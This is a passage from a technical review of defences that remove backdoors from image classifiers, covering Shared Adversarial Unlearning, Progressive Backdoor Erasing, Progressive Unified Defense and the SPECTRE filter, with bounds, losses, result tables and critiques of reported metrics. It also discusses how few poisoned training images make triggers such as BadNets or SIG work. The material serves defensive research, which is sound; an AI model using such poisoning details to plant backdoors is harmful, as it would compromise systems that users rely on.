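SAU first compares the original backdoored model (weights $\theta'$) with the model being repaired (weights $\theta$). An adversarial example that fools the model being repaired falls into one of three groups.

| Prediction of the original model | Prediction of the repaired model | Could it be a trigger that still works? |
|---|---|---|
| a wrong class | the same wrong class | yes |
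| the true class | a wrong class | only if the trigger failed on this image before the repair |
| a wrong class | a different wrong class | only if the trigger failed on this image before the repair |

If the trigger works on an image of a dog in the original model and still works after the repair, both models assign the triggered image to the target class, so it is a shared adversarial example. A perturbed image can't be this triggered image if the repaired model classifies it as "cat" and the original classifies it as "frog" or, correctly, as "dog".

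Wei and colleagues turn this into a chain of bounds. Let $D$ be the clean images outside the target class, and $D_s$ the ones among them on which the trigger works in the original model. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of allowed perturbations. The backdoor risk $\mathcal R_{bd}$ is the share of $D$ that the repaired model sends to the target class once the trigger is applied, which is the ASR measured on $D$. The adversarial risk $\mathcal R_{adv}$ is the share of $D$ for which at least one perturbation in $\mathcal S$ fools the repaired model. Between the two they place a "sub-adversarial risk":

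$$\mathcal R_{sub}=\frac{1}{|D|}\Bigl(\#\{x\in D_s:\exists r\in\mathcal S,\; f(x+r;\theta)=f(x+r;\theta')\neq y\}+\#\{x\in D\setminus D_s:\exists r\in\mathcal S,\; f(x+r;\theta)\neq y\}\Bigr).$$

For images on which the trigger used to work, it counts only shared adversarial examples. For the remaining images, it counts any adversarial example. If the change made by the trigger lies in $\mathcal S$ for every image, then

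$$\mathcal R_{bd}\;\le\;\mathcal R_{sub}\;\le\;\mathcal R_{adv}.$$

To prove the left inequality, suppose the trigger still works on some image against the repaired model. The triggered copy is a shared adversarial example if the image is in $D_s$, and still an adversarial example if it isn't. $\mathcal R_{sub}$ counts it in both cases. The right inequality holds because every shared adversarial example is an adversarial example.

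Wei and colleagues also show that if the trigger adds the same pattern to every image, a universal version of the risk, which I-BAU tries to reduce, bounds the backdoor risk. If the defender knows the target class, counting only the shared examples misclassified as that class gives an even tighter bound.

The chain is correct but may be very loose. $\mathcal R_{sub}$ counts an image as soon as one allowed perturbation misleads both models in the same way. When the budget is large enough to contain a visible trigger, most images may still count long after the backdoor is gone, and a bound near 100% can't rule out a high ASR. Shared mistakes also don't have to come from the backdoor, because the repaired model starts as a copy of the original and inherits its ordinary weaknesses. Wei and colleagues' learning curves provide better evidence, since the shared adversarial risk falls along with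 the ASR during training.

### From the bound to a training procedure

A defender can't compute $\mathcal R_{sub}$ without knowing which images the trigger works on and which class it targets. Wei and colleagues therefore make two simplifications. One is to treat the trigger as if it worked on every image in $D$, which changes the risk by at most one minus the original ASR. That is at most one percentage point for an attack with an ASR of 99%, but up to about 10 points for their WaNet model on CIFAR-10, which has an ASR of 89.73%. The simplified risk is smaller than $\mathcal R_{sub}$, so it no longer strictly bounds the backdoor risk.

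The set then includes the clean images of the target class, since the defender doesn't know which ones these are. This should do little harm, because the trigger can't cause a mistake on an image that already belongs to the target class, and with ten classes these images make up only about a tenth of the set.

What remains is to replace counts, which have no useful gradient, with losses. To find a shared adversarial example $\tilde x=x+r$, SAU maximizes a weighted sum of two terms:

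$$L_{adv}=\tfrac12\bigl(L(\tilde x,y;\theta)+L(\tilde x,y;\theta')\bigr),\qquad L_{share}=-\mathrm{JS}\bigl(p(\tilde x;\theta),\,p(\tilde x;\theta')\bigr).$$

$L_{adv}$ is large when both models assign the true class a low probability. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Maximizing $L_{share}$ therefore favours perturbations on which the models agree.

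To unlearn the example, SAU looks up the class $\tilde y$ that the original model assigns to $\tilde x$. If this is wrong, SAU lowers the repaired model's probability for it by minimizing

$$L_{sar}=-\log\bigl(1-p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x;\theta)\bigr).$$

If the original model classifies $\tilde x$ correctly, this loss is zero. An ordinary classification loss $L_{cl}$ on the unperturbed images protects clean accuracy. The whole procedure is as follows:

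1. Make a copy of the backdoored model to repair, and keep the original fixed.
2. For each batch of clean images, run five steps of PGD on $0.01\,L_{adv}+L_{share}$, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.2.
3. Update the copy to reduce $L_{cl}+L_{sar}$, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001.
4. Repeat for 100 passes through the clean set on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, or 20 on Tiny-ImageNet.

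The networks with batch normalization rescale their activations using averages gathered during training. Wei and colleagues hold these averages fixed because a small set of mixed clean and adversarial images would distort them.

At the first update the two models are identical, so every adversarial example is shared and the divergence is zero. $L_{adv}$ alone determines the direction of the attack, and its weight of 0.01 makes no difference because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. The preference for shared examples starts to matter once the copy differs from the original. Adversarial fine-tuning, described in the previous section, computes all its examples at this starting point, so it too uses only mistakes that the original model makes.

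Wei and colleagues used these settings for every attack, which answers the main objection to the results of Mu and colleagues, who adjusted the budget for each attack. However, Wei and colleagues' budget of 51/255, for pixel values from 0 to 1, is more than six times the usual 8/255.

The Blend trigger used in these tests barely fits within this budget, but a white patch on a dark background exceeds it and so violates the assumption behind the bounds.

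### Results on seven attacks

The tests used a clean set of 5% of the training data and models with 10% of their training images poisoned. They covered the five common attacks, SSBA, and LF, which uses a smooth trigger without fine detail. The table below is for CIFAR-10 with a pre-activation ResNet-18, and each cell gives ASR, clean accuracy and recovery accuracy in percent.

| Backdoor attack | Before | I-BAU | SAU |
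|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03 / 91.32 / 4.67 | 1.21 / 89.15 / 88.88 | 1.53 / 89.31 / 88.81 |
| Blend | 99.92 / 93.47 / 0.08 | 13.99 / 88.66 / 53.23 | 6.14 / 90.96 / 64.89 |
| SIG | 98.27 / 84.48 / 1.72 | 1.28 / 85.85 / 55.19 | 1.67 / 88.56 / 57.96 |
| Input-aware | 98.26 / 90.67 / 1.66 | 63.36 / 90.29 / 32.70 | 1.27 / 91.59 / 88.54 |
| LF | 99.28 / 93.19 / 0.71 | 21.83 / 89.09 / 64.37 | 4.18 / 90.32 / 81.54 |

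SAU reduced ASR to 1.02% for WaNet and 1.79% for SSBA, and its average ASR over all seven attacks was 2.51%. I-BAU performed as well as SAU against BadNets and SIG, which add much the same pattern to every image. SAU's advantage was largest for the input-aware attack, where the assumption of a single pattern fails.

The method can work even when the trigger doesn't fit within the budget, as the BadNets result shows. Wei and colleagues also halved the budget to 0.1, which is too small for the Blend trigger as well. Blend's ASR was 6.06%, almost the same as before, and the average over the seven attacks was 2.55%. The bounds therefore can't be the reason the method removes these backdoors, though they may have led Wei and colleagues to it.

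The poisoning rate made little difference either. With half the training data poisoned, SAU left BadNets at 2.31%, Blend at 4.63% and LF at 1.77%. Across poisoning rates from 10% to 50%, the worst result was 11.58%, for Blend at 30%.

Results were more mixed on other networks and data sets. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, an older type of network without batch normalization, the average ASR was 3.92% after SAU and 44.48% after I-BAU. But when the attacker poisoned only 5% of the data, SIG still had an ASR of 73.47% after SAU on the same network. On Tiny-ImageNet with the ResNet-18, SAU reduced the ASR of BadNets, Blend, LF and the input-aware attack to below 1% but failed against WaNet. In the same setting, I-BAU left BadNets at 98.31% and Blend at 92.96%.

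The comparison with neuron pruning depends heavily on the pruning threshold. Pruning left Blend at 84.88% in these tests, but at 1.81% in those of Mu and colleagues. Wei and colleagues used one threshold for all attacks, whereas BackdoorBench by default searches for the best threshold on the test set, which a real defender couldn't do.

### Choosing the examples and choosing the loss

SAU differs from ordinary adversarial training in the examples it generates and in the loss it uses to unlearn them. Wei and colleagues tested these two parts on Tiny-ImageNet by swapping one at a time. They ran each combination five times for 20 passes, on models that started at about 56% accuracy. Each cell gives ASR and clean accuracy.

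| Adversarial examples | Loss for unlearning | BadNets | Blend | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared | avoid the original model's wrong class | 0.27 / 50.60 | 0.02 / 51.47 | 0.72 / 51.31 |
| shared | learn the true class | 0.30 / 37.21 | 1.77 / 38.35 | 0.17 / 36.68 |
| ordinary | avoid the original model's wrong class | 28.57 / 53.05 | 69.22 / 53.16 | 68.65 / 52.57 |
| ordinary | learn the true class | 2.48 / 46.66 | 38.03 / 46.39 | 13.68 / 46.69 |

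The top row is SAU and the bottom row is ordinary adversarial training. For Blend, SAU removes almost all of the backdoor, and its accuracy is 5 points higher.

The search for shared examples clearly lowers ASR the most. When SAU's loss is used with ordinary adversarial examples, the Blend trigger still works on more than two thirds of images. This is probably because ordinary PGD attacks only the model being repaired. As that model changes, fewer of its adversarial examples fool the original model, and the loss excludes every example that the original classifies correctly.

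Switching to shared adversarial examples while still teaching the true class lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points. It should have raised accuracy if irrelevant adversarial examples were the reason adversarial training lowers it. The gentler loss function preserves accuracy, adding 13 to 15 points when the examples are shared. Teaching a network only to avoid one particular wrong answer is easier than teaching it to recognise heavily perturbed images.

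The ordinary adversarial training in this test also used a budget of 0.2. A smaller budget would probably have reduced accuracy less, so the bottom row is a poor estimate of how well adversarial fine-tuning would do with a budget chosen for it.

### Triggered images that move to a third class

The gentler loss is small whenever the repaired model avoids the original model's wrong class, even if its new answer is also wrong. The backdoor risk also leaves out these errors, because it counts only triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. In several of Wei and colleagues' tests, SAU brought ASR close to zero while the repaired model still misclassified most triggered images. The table compares these cases with Neural Cleanse on the same models.

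| Data, network and attack | Repair | ASR | Recovery accuracy | Other wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19, BadNets | SAU | 0.08 | 32.77 | 67.15 |
| | Neural Cleanse | 1.00 | 88.01 | 10.99 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19, Blend | SAU | 1.32 | 23.74 | 74.94 |
| | Neural Cleanse | 1.79 | 74.13 | 24.08 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18, LF | SAU | 0.37 | 16.89 | 82.74 |
| | Neural Cleanse | 1.34 | 77.37 | 21.29 |
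| GTSRB, VGG19, input-aware | SAU | 0.01 | 11.34 | 88.65 |
| | Neural Cleanse | 0.02 | 94.22 | 5.76 |

The Neural Cleanse rows show that the same networks can recognise most of these images after a different repair, so the triggers don't simply make the images too hard to recognise. In the last case SAU made recovery worse, since the backdoored model classified 22.35% of the triggered images correctly before any defence. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAU left Blend at 0.06% with a recovery accuracy of 25.27%, about half of the repaired model's accuracy on ordinary images. For BadNets on the same data, recovery was essentially complete, at 51.15% against a clean accuracy of 51.52%.

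The gradient of $L_{sar}$ suggests why this happens. One step of gradient descent changes the scores in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial L_{sar}}{\partial z_{\tilde y}}=-p_{\tilde y},\qquad -\frac{\partial L_{sar}}{\partial z_j}=p_{\tilde y}\,\frac{p_j}{1-p_{\tilde y}}\quad\text{for } j\neq\tilde y .$$

The wrong class $\tilde y$ goes down, and the other classes go up, with those that already have more probability gaining more. The search for $\tilde x$ has just lowered the true class's probability, so a third class may gain more than the true class.

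In the three-class example from the earlier sections, the image with some evidence for class 2 had scores of 2.76 for the target, 0.30 for its true class and 2.14 for class 2 after two steps of the attack. Minimizing $L_{sar}$ on this image pushes the class 2 score up about six times as hard as the true class score, whereas training on the true label would push up only the true class score. The published ablation doesn't report recovery accuracy, so nobody has checked whether training on true labels would repair these images while lowering clean accuracy.

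The attacker can no longer make the model classify a stop sign as "speed limit 50", but the model may still classify a stop sign with the trigger as some other wrong sign.

The usual summary score, the defence effectiveness rating, doesn't include recovery accuracy. It adds the drop in ASR to 1, subtracts the drop in clean accuracy and halves the result, counting an increase in either as a drop of zero. On GTSRB with VGG19, SAU had the best average rating at 86.26%, followed by I-BAU at 85.72% and Neural Cleanse at 85.56%. The order was reversed for recovery accuracy, with Neural Cleanse at 78.50%, I-BAU at 58.21% and SAU at 39.85%.

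### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, a later paper by another group, compared SAU with FT-SAM, which uses no adversarial images, and with the paper's own method. The comparison confirms that SAU lowers ASR but also shows a drawback. The table gives average ASR and clean accuracy over six attacks.

| Data and network | Before | SAU | FT-SAM | The paper's own method |
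|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.71 / 93.73 | 1.14 / 89.96 | 2.02 / 92.86 | 2.43 / 92.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.54 / 92.20 | 2.59 / 88.15 | 6.46 / 90.25 | 1.73 / 89.40 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.95 / 94.23 | 0.09 / 92.85 | 34.09 / 94.57 | 2.39 / 93.94 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, SAU's ASR is less than a point lower than FT-SAM's, but its accuracy is nearly 3 points lower. For BadNets, SAU lowered accuracy by 8 points. Most users would probably choose FT-SAM there. On GTSRB, FT-SAM left ASR at 100% for BadNets and 60.78% for Blend, while SAU brought both below 0.5%. This is fairly good evidence that SAU's adversarial examples have an effect that further training on clean images doesn't. None of these comparisons includes recovery accuracy.

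*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats the repair as a new task that should make the network forget the backdoor and nothing else. By its analysis, a useful perturbation must resemble the backdoor's features while preserving the main content of the image. This requirement is stricter than SAU's, which any perturbation meets if it causes both models to make the same mistake.

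In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran the same repairs on models without a backdoor to test how much of the lost accuracy comes from removing one. For each of eleven random seeds, they trained a BadNets model on CIFAR-10 and a twin on data with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor. I-BAU lowered the twins' accuracy by 5.70 points on average, while plain fine-tuning lowered it by 0.13. Both I-BAU and SAU lowered the twins' accuracy more than the backdoored models'.

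Part of the difference is because the twins started about 2 points higher and had more accuracy to lose. But these repairs evidently reduce accuracy whether or not a model has a backdoor, as expected if much of the training goes into perturbations unrelated to any backdoor.

Xu and colleagues also explain why some repairs seem to improve a model. BackdoorBench trains its WaNet, BPP and input-aware models without lowering the learning rate, which leaves their accuracy below what they could reach, and further training raises it. Wei and colleagues used BackdoorBench's settings, so this is probably why the input-aware model gained almost a point of accuracy after SAU.

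Average accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. In a ten-class problem, a loss of 10 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only one point. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which unlearning a backdoor harmed the target class more than the others. SAU could be prone to this because its loss repeatedly lowers the probability of the target class on perturbed images, which might also reduce accuracy on ordinary images of that class. Wei and colleagues report only overall accuracy in their tables, so readers can't tell whether SAU harmed the target class.

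## Cleaning the model and the data in turn when no image is known to be clean

All the repairs described so far start from images the defender knows to be free of triggers. Someone who trained a model on images gathered from the web may have only the training data, an unknown share of which may be poisoned. Mu and colleagues designed Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE) for this case. It uses a partly repaired model to find clean images, then uses those images to repair the model further.

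### The loop

PBE starts with the backdoored model, whose weights are $\theta'$, and its training data.

1. Draw a suspect set at random from the training data.
2. Repair the model by adversarial fine-tuning on the suspect set, first on the adversarial examples and then on the images themselves, using the labels in the training data.
3. Run every training image through the original model and the repaired one, and measure how similar the two outputs are.
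4. Make the images with the most similar outputs the new suspect set, and return to step 2 with the repaired model.

Step 3 compares the logits, which are the class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. If $a(x;\theta)$ is the vector of logits and $\theta^t$ the weights after round $t$, the similarity is the cosine

$$S_{\theta',\theta^t}(x)=\frac{\langle a(x;\theta'),\,a(x;\theta^t)\rangle}{|a(x;\theta')|\,|a(x;\theta^t)|}.$$

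A clean image should score close to 1, because both models classify it correctly. A poisoned image should score lower, because the original model predicts the target class and a well-repaired model predicts the true one. Mu and colleagues keep only the top 10% or 20% of the training images in the first rounds, because the repair is still incomplete, and 70% in later rounds.

The three-class example from the earlier sections shows why the ranking is unreliable at first. A poisoned image of class 1, with the trigger at full strength, has scores of 4, 2 and 0 in the original model. If the repair has only halved the trigger weight, the new scores are 2, 2 and 0. The similarity between the old and new scores is then 0.95, which is hard to distinguish from the 1 of a clean image. Once the trigger weight reaches zero, the similarity drops to 0.45.

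In the example, the first repair works even though a tenth of the suspect set is poisoned, because the clean images together weaken the backdoor more than the poisoned ones strengthen it. Training on the adversarial version of a clean class 1 image lowers the target's trigger weight by 0.22. PGD moves a poisoned image away from the target class, which removes half of the trigger. Training on the result raises the trigger weight by 0.37, because the image still pairs the other half of the trigger with the target label. The combined effect of nine clean images is therefore about five times that of one poisoned image.

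The second half of step 2, which trains on the unperturbed images, has no such protection. Clean images contain no trigger, so in the linear example they don't change the trigger weight and can't offset the increase from poisoned images. Each remaining poisoned image also does more damage as the repair progresses. It raises the weight by 0.13 while the backdoor is intact, by 0.53 when the repair has halved the weight, and by 0.89 when the repair has removed it.

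### Results without clean data

Mu and colleagues ran the loop on models trained with 10% of the data poisoned. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy after the loop, in percent. The table leaves out the input-aware attack, whose figures exactly repeat the results with a clean set.

| Backdoor attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.30 / 94.02 | 12.31 / 90.13 | 8.25 / 58.23 |
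| Blend | 1.16 / 93.04 | 8.74 / 90.10 | 4.23 / 60.21 |
| SIG | 1.76 / 93.56 | 7.59 / 90.31 | 7.41 / 60.01 |
| WaNet | 0.86 / 93.67 | 3.63 / 91.23 | 6.41 / 57.98 |

On CIFAR-10, doing without a clean set makes little difference except for BadNets, where ASR is 11.30% instead of 1.09%. On GTSRB, it makes a difference for all four attacks, since with a clean set ASR is below 2% for all four and accuracy is about 4 to 5 points higher.

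Mu and colleagues explain the BadNets result by saying that a visible trigger needs only a few poisoned images, and that their filter always misses some. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) measured how few are enough for a single coloured pixel by training CIFAR-10 models from scratch with different numbers of poisoned images. ASR was 89% with 250 poisoned images and 63% with 125, and the attack stopped working at around 64. Niu and colleagues later found that PBE catches 4,941 of 5,000 poisoned BadNets images, which leaves 59. This is close to the number at which a single pixel starts to work, and a BadNets patch usually covers several pixels.

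There is also a theoretical reason to expect that few poisoned images suffice. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solve a simple two-class model exactly to find how strong a trigger must be to reach a given ASR at a given poisoned share $\pi$. For a linear classifier, the required strength $\alpha$ grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned images needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can also learn a feature that responds to the square of the trigger, $\alpha$ grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, and the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. Doubling the trigger's strength then makes up for losing fifteen of every sixteen poisoned images. The theory describes training from scratch on idealised data, so it applies only loosely to a model that has been repaired several times.

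But a faint trigger can still be strong. Hayase and colleagues also tested faint stripes like those of SIG, and 125 poisoned images gave an ASR of 91%, compared with 63% for the coloured pixel. In the formulas of Seddik and Seddik, a trigger's strength is measured relative to how much ordinary images vary in the same direction (their commentary mistakenly states the reverse). Photographs vary little along fine, regular stripes, so even faint stripes may be strong in this sense.

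The explanation that Mu and colleagues give doesn't fully account for this. By the later count, PBE misses 44 of 5,000 SIG images, not many fewer than for BadNets, yet SIG ends at 1.76%. Missed images can explain why BadNets does worse than it did with a clean set, but not why it does worse than SIG. One untested possibility is that PGD reproduces stripes more easily than a patch, so the adversarial step of each round undoes more of what the model learns from the missed SIG images.

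The problem doesn't appear in the all-to-all results on CIFAR-10, where BadNets ended at 0.68% and no attack ended above 1.07%. With an all-to-all backdoor, the network has to learn a separate target for each of the ten classes. The missed images are divided among those classes, so each class may have too few for the network to learn its target.

### A ranking score that cannot be what it seems

Mu and colleagues report that the ranking improves as the loop proceeds, with its average precision for Blend on CIFAR-10 rising from 0.25 to 0.93. Average precision is computed by finding, at each image of the class being sought, what share of the images up to and including that one belong to the class, and then averaging these shares. Mu and colleagues describe a ranking with clean images at the top, which suggests that clean images are the class being sought.

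If 90% of the images are clean, an average precision of 0.25 is impossible. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, worked out the lowest value that any ranking can have. The worst ranking puts all $N$ other images first. When the tester then reaches the $i$-th of the $P$ images being sought, the share is $i/(i+N)$, so

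$$\mathrm{AP}_{\min}=\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{i+N}\;\approx\;1+\frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ now stands for the share of images being sought. With 45,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images, the minimum is 0.74. Even with equal numbers it is 0.31. A value of 0.25 is possible only if clean images make up at most about 42% of the ranking.

The most likely explanation is that the score is computed with poisoned images as the positive class. If they make up 10% of the images, the minimum score is 0.05 and a random ranking scores about 0.10. The first round would then already be better than chance, and 0.93 would be a very good result. Niu and colleagues describe the ranking both with poisoned images at the top and with clean ones at the top, so the two could easily have been confused. Mu and colleagues may also have used a different mix of images.

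The difference affects how to read the 0.93, because a random ranking of data that are 90% clean has an average precision of 0.90 for clean images. If clean images were the class being sought, the final ranking would be hardly better than chance.

### Progressive Unified Defense

Niu and colleagues extended the loop in 2024 and called the result Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), because it is also meant to protect the model against adversarial examples. PBE draws new images from the whole training set in each round, whereas PUD starts with a suspect set, a random 10% of the training data in the main tests, and only removes images from it. PUD also adds three components.

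The first is an averaged "teacher" model. After each update of the model under repair, now called the student, the teacher's weights $\eta$ move a little toward the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\eta^{t+1}=\alpha\,\eta^t+(1-\alpha)\,\theta^{t+1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.99 at first and 0.999 later. The teacher is now used for comparing images with the original model, and the student's loss includes a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher on adversarial examples. The defender keeps the teacher at the end. Niu and colleagues list the averaging as one step per round, but at 0.99 the starting weights would still make up half of the teacher after 69 rounds, so they presumably average after every training step.

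The second component is SPECTRE, a filter Hayase and colleagues designed to clean a training set before retraining. It examines the hidden activations of a network trained on the poisoned data, one class at a time. An older filter, Spectral Signatures, looks for outliers along the direction in which the activations vary most. Poisoned images often differ from clean ones along a direction with little variation, where this filter misses them.

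SPECTRE therefore reduces the activations to fewer dimensions and estimates the mean and covariance of the clean images with a method that tolerates some outliers. It then rescales the activations so that clean images vary about equally in every direction, which makes the poisoned ones stand out. Each image with rescaled activations $h_i$ gets the score

$$\tau_i=\frac{h_i^{\top}Q\,h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right),$$

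where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the rescaled activations and $\alpha$ is now a setting of the filter. At $\alpha=0$ the score measures only how far the image lies from the centre. At very large $\alpha$ it counts only the direction of greatest variation. Hayase and colleagues use 4. In one test with 500 poisoned images, the single direction missed 118 of them and the setting of 4 missed none.

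The defender must estimate how many images are poisoned, and SPECTRE removes 1.5 times the estimated number. It treats the class with the highest average score as the target class. In tests with 125, 250 and 500 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, the attack success rate after retraining was at most 0.1%.

The third component makes use of the poisoned images that the filters catch. PUD trains the student to get the labels of these images wrong, by gradient ascent on the usual loss. It minimizes

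$$-L(x,y;\theta)+\beta\sum_k\omega_k\,|\theta_k-\theta'_k|$$

averaged over the caught images, where $y$ is the attacker's label. The second term penalises moving each weight away from its original value, and $\omega_k$ is larger for weights that affect the loss more.

The penalty is needed because the loss has no upper limit. The loss pushes the target's score down in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the target's probability. This push is weak while the model is still sure of the target class and grows as the backdoor disappears, so without a penalty the training would go on damaging the model. The objective doesn't include the true class, so a triggered image may leave the target class and end up in a third one, as with Shared Adversarial Unlearning. Niu and colleagues report no recovery accuracy.

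### What the three additions contribute

The table compares PBE and PUD on CIFAR-10, with the same fixed suspect set. Each cell gives ASR and clean accuracy.

| Backdoor attack | PBE | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.41 / 87.91 | 1.44 / 93.34 |
| Blend | 1.15 / 90.88 | 0.55 / 92.01 |
| SIG | 3.53 / 89.35 | 0.31 / 92.48 |
| Input-aware | 0.57 / 92.33 | 0.53 / 92.32 |
| WaNet | 0.83 / 93.84 | 0.76 / 94.07 |

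On GTSRB, attack success rates after PUD were below 1% for every attack, and accuracy stayed above 97%. PUD's gains are largest for BadNets and SIG, and on CIFAR-10 it improves accuracy at least as noticeably as it lowers the attack success rate.

For Blend, SIG and the input-aware attack, PUD leaves a lower ASR on CIFAR-10 than adversarial fine-tuning with a clean set. Niu and colleagues conclude that a partly poisoned set can be better than a clean one if the filtering is good. But the comparison isn't equal, because their suspect set has 5,000 images, about 4,500 of them clean if it is poisoned at the usual 10%, while the clean set has 2,500.

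Their ablation uses Blend on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the computing cost in the paper's units.

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBE | 1.15 | 90.88 | 50.64 | 346 |
| PBE with averaged teacher | 0.84 | 90.36 | 56.74 | 419 |
| PBE with SPECTRE | 1.02 | 92.36 | 61.13 | 457 |
| PBE with gradient ascent | 0.48 | 90.61 | 50.67 | 401 |
| PUD (all three) | 0.55 | 92.01 | 59.35 | 664 |

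Gradient ascent alone gives the lowest ASR, and SPECTRE alone gives the highest clean and adversarial accuracy. The full method is slightly worse than the best single addition on each measure and takes almost twice as much compute as PBE. On this evidence, someone who only wants to remove the backdoor could leave out the teacher.

However, Blend is a poor choice for the ablation. PBE had already brought its ASR down to 1.15%, and the best and worst results differ by only about 60 of the 9,000 test images outside the target class. BadNets or SIG would have left more room for improvement.

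### Counting the clean images that go too

Niu and colleagues also count how many poisoned images each filter catches. With 500 poisoned BadNets images, the ranking used in PBE catches 455, SPECTRE catches 488 and PUD catches 499. For Blend and SIG, PUD catches all 500. With 5,000 poisoned BadNets images, PBE's ranking catches 4,941, SPECTRE catches 4,259 and PUD catches 4,992.

These counts leave out the clean images that the filters discard. A filter that threw away everything would catch all 5,000. The settings allow some estimates:

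- If PBE keeps 70% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it discards 15,000. At most 5,000 of these can be poisoned, so at least 10,000 of the 45,000 clean images go as well, or 22%.
- SPECTRE discards clean images by design. If Niu and colleagues kept its usual rule, it removed 750 images to catch 488, and 262 of them were clean.
- With 5,000 poisoned images the same rule removes 7,500. SPECTRE caught 4,259 BadNets images, so it would have discarded 3,241 clean ones, all from the target class, which has only about 5,000.

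The last case shows that the number of poisoned images caught can mean little on its own. About 10,000 images carry the target label, and half of them are poisoned, so removing 7,500 at random would catch about 3,750 poisoned images. Spectral Signatures caught 3,465 under this rule, which is worse than chance.

Losing clean images probably matters less to PBE in its later rounds, when it still has 35,000 images to train on, than to PUD, which can't replace the images it removes from its 5,000. Niu and colleagues attribute the better adversarial accuracy with SPECTRE to the larger number of images left in the suspect set, so the missing count would help explain their ablation.

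In a further test, they retrained models from scratch on the data that SPECTRE had filtered. For BadNets, 741 poisoned images remained and ASR was 93.08%, close to the 94% that Hayase and colleagues found with 500 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger. ASR was 98.17% for SIG, with 151 poisoned images remaining, and 39.67% for Blend, with 176. Catching 97% of the poisoned images may therefore barely weaken the attack when the defender retrains from scratch.

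The SIG counts are also doubtful evidence that the filters can find correctly labelled poison. SIG, as Barni and colleagues defined it, alters only images of the target class and keeps their correct labels, but Niu and colleagues probably put the stripes on images of other classes too and relabelled those. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 5,000 correctly labelled poisoned images would be the entire target class. PUD is reported to have removed all 5,000 poisoned images, yet its final accuracy is 92.78%, which would be hard to reach without any images of one of the ten classes. The similarity ranking should also have trouble with correctly labelled poison, because the original and the repaired model both assign such an image to the target class, yet PBE caught 4,956 of the 5,000.

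### Two results for the same method

The 2022 paper reports an ASR of 11.30% for PBE against BadNets on CIFAR-10. The 2024 paper reports 3.41% in its main comparison and 11.30% in a later table. The 11.30% comes from the version that can choose images from the whole training set, and the 3.41% comes from the version given a fixed tenth of it.

Having a tenth of the data could explain why accuracy is 6 points lower in the second case, but it is harder to see why ASR is lower too. The filtering counts don't explain this, since PBE misses 45 poisoned images in the smaller set and 59 in the larger one, so a larger share of the smaller set is poisoned. On GTSRB, the smaller set is better on both measures, with an ASR of 2.91% and an accuracy of 95.24%, against 12.31% and 90.13%. For SIG on CIFAR-10, the smaller set has the higher ASR.

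Reported results for PBE differ even on what seems to be the same test. For WaNet on CIFAR-10 with the whole training set, Mu and colleagues report an ASR of 0.86% and an accuracy of 93.67%, while Niu and colleagues report 6.70% and 89.30%. Both report the same figures for the model before the repair. Differences between runs or in the perturbation budgets could explain the discrepancy. Either way, a gap of a few points between PBE and another method is uncertain.

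The 2024 comparison using the whole training set also gives PUD an advantage over PBE. PBE starts from the fully backdoored model, but before PUD starts, SPECTRE filters the data and Niu and colleagues train a new model on what is left. For Blend, this alone lowers ASR to 39.67%.

### Attacking the poisoned images themselves

PBE and PUD make adversarial examples to repair the model, and compare two models to find the poisoned images. *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a method that finds the poisoned images with the adversarial attack itself. Yin, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, using the five common attacks and TrojanNN, then ran PGD on every training image until the prediction changed.

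Poisoned images needed more steps than clean ones under all six attacks, and the difference was largest under WaNet, TrojanNN and the input-aware attack. When a poisoned image left the target class, it went to its true class at least 40% of the time, far more often than it would if images spread evenly across classes.

Yin and colleagues say poisoned images need more steps because the model classifies them with great confidence, which makes their gradients small. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so small gradients don't shorten its steps. A better explanation is that poisoned images lie further from the edge of their class. In the three-class example, the true class leads the target class by 2 points on an ordinary image, and the target class leads the true class by 2 points on a triggered image, so both images are 0.41 from the boundary. If the trigger weight is 6 instead of 4, the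 lead on the triggered image grows to 4 points, and that image is 0.60 from the boundary while the ordinary image is 0.30 away. In this linear setting, poisoned images are harder to move only if the trigger adds more than twice the ordinary lead, so a backdoor that is only just strong enough to work might not show the effect.

The example also fits the second observation. The quickest way for PGD to move the image out of the target class is to cancel the trigger, which leaves the evidence for the image's true class. Yin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, based on neurons that respond to the trigger. The vision-transformer tests described earlier suggest that images return to their true class less reliably when there are more classes.

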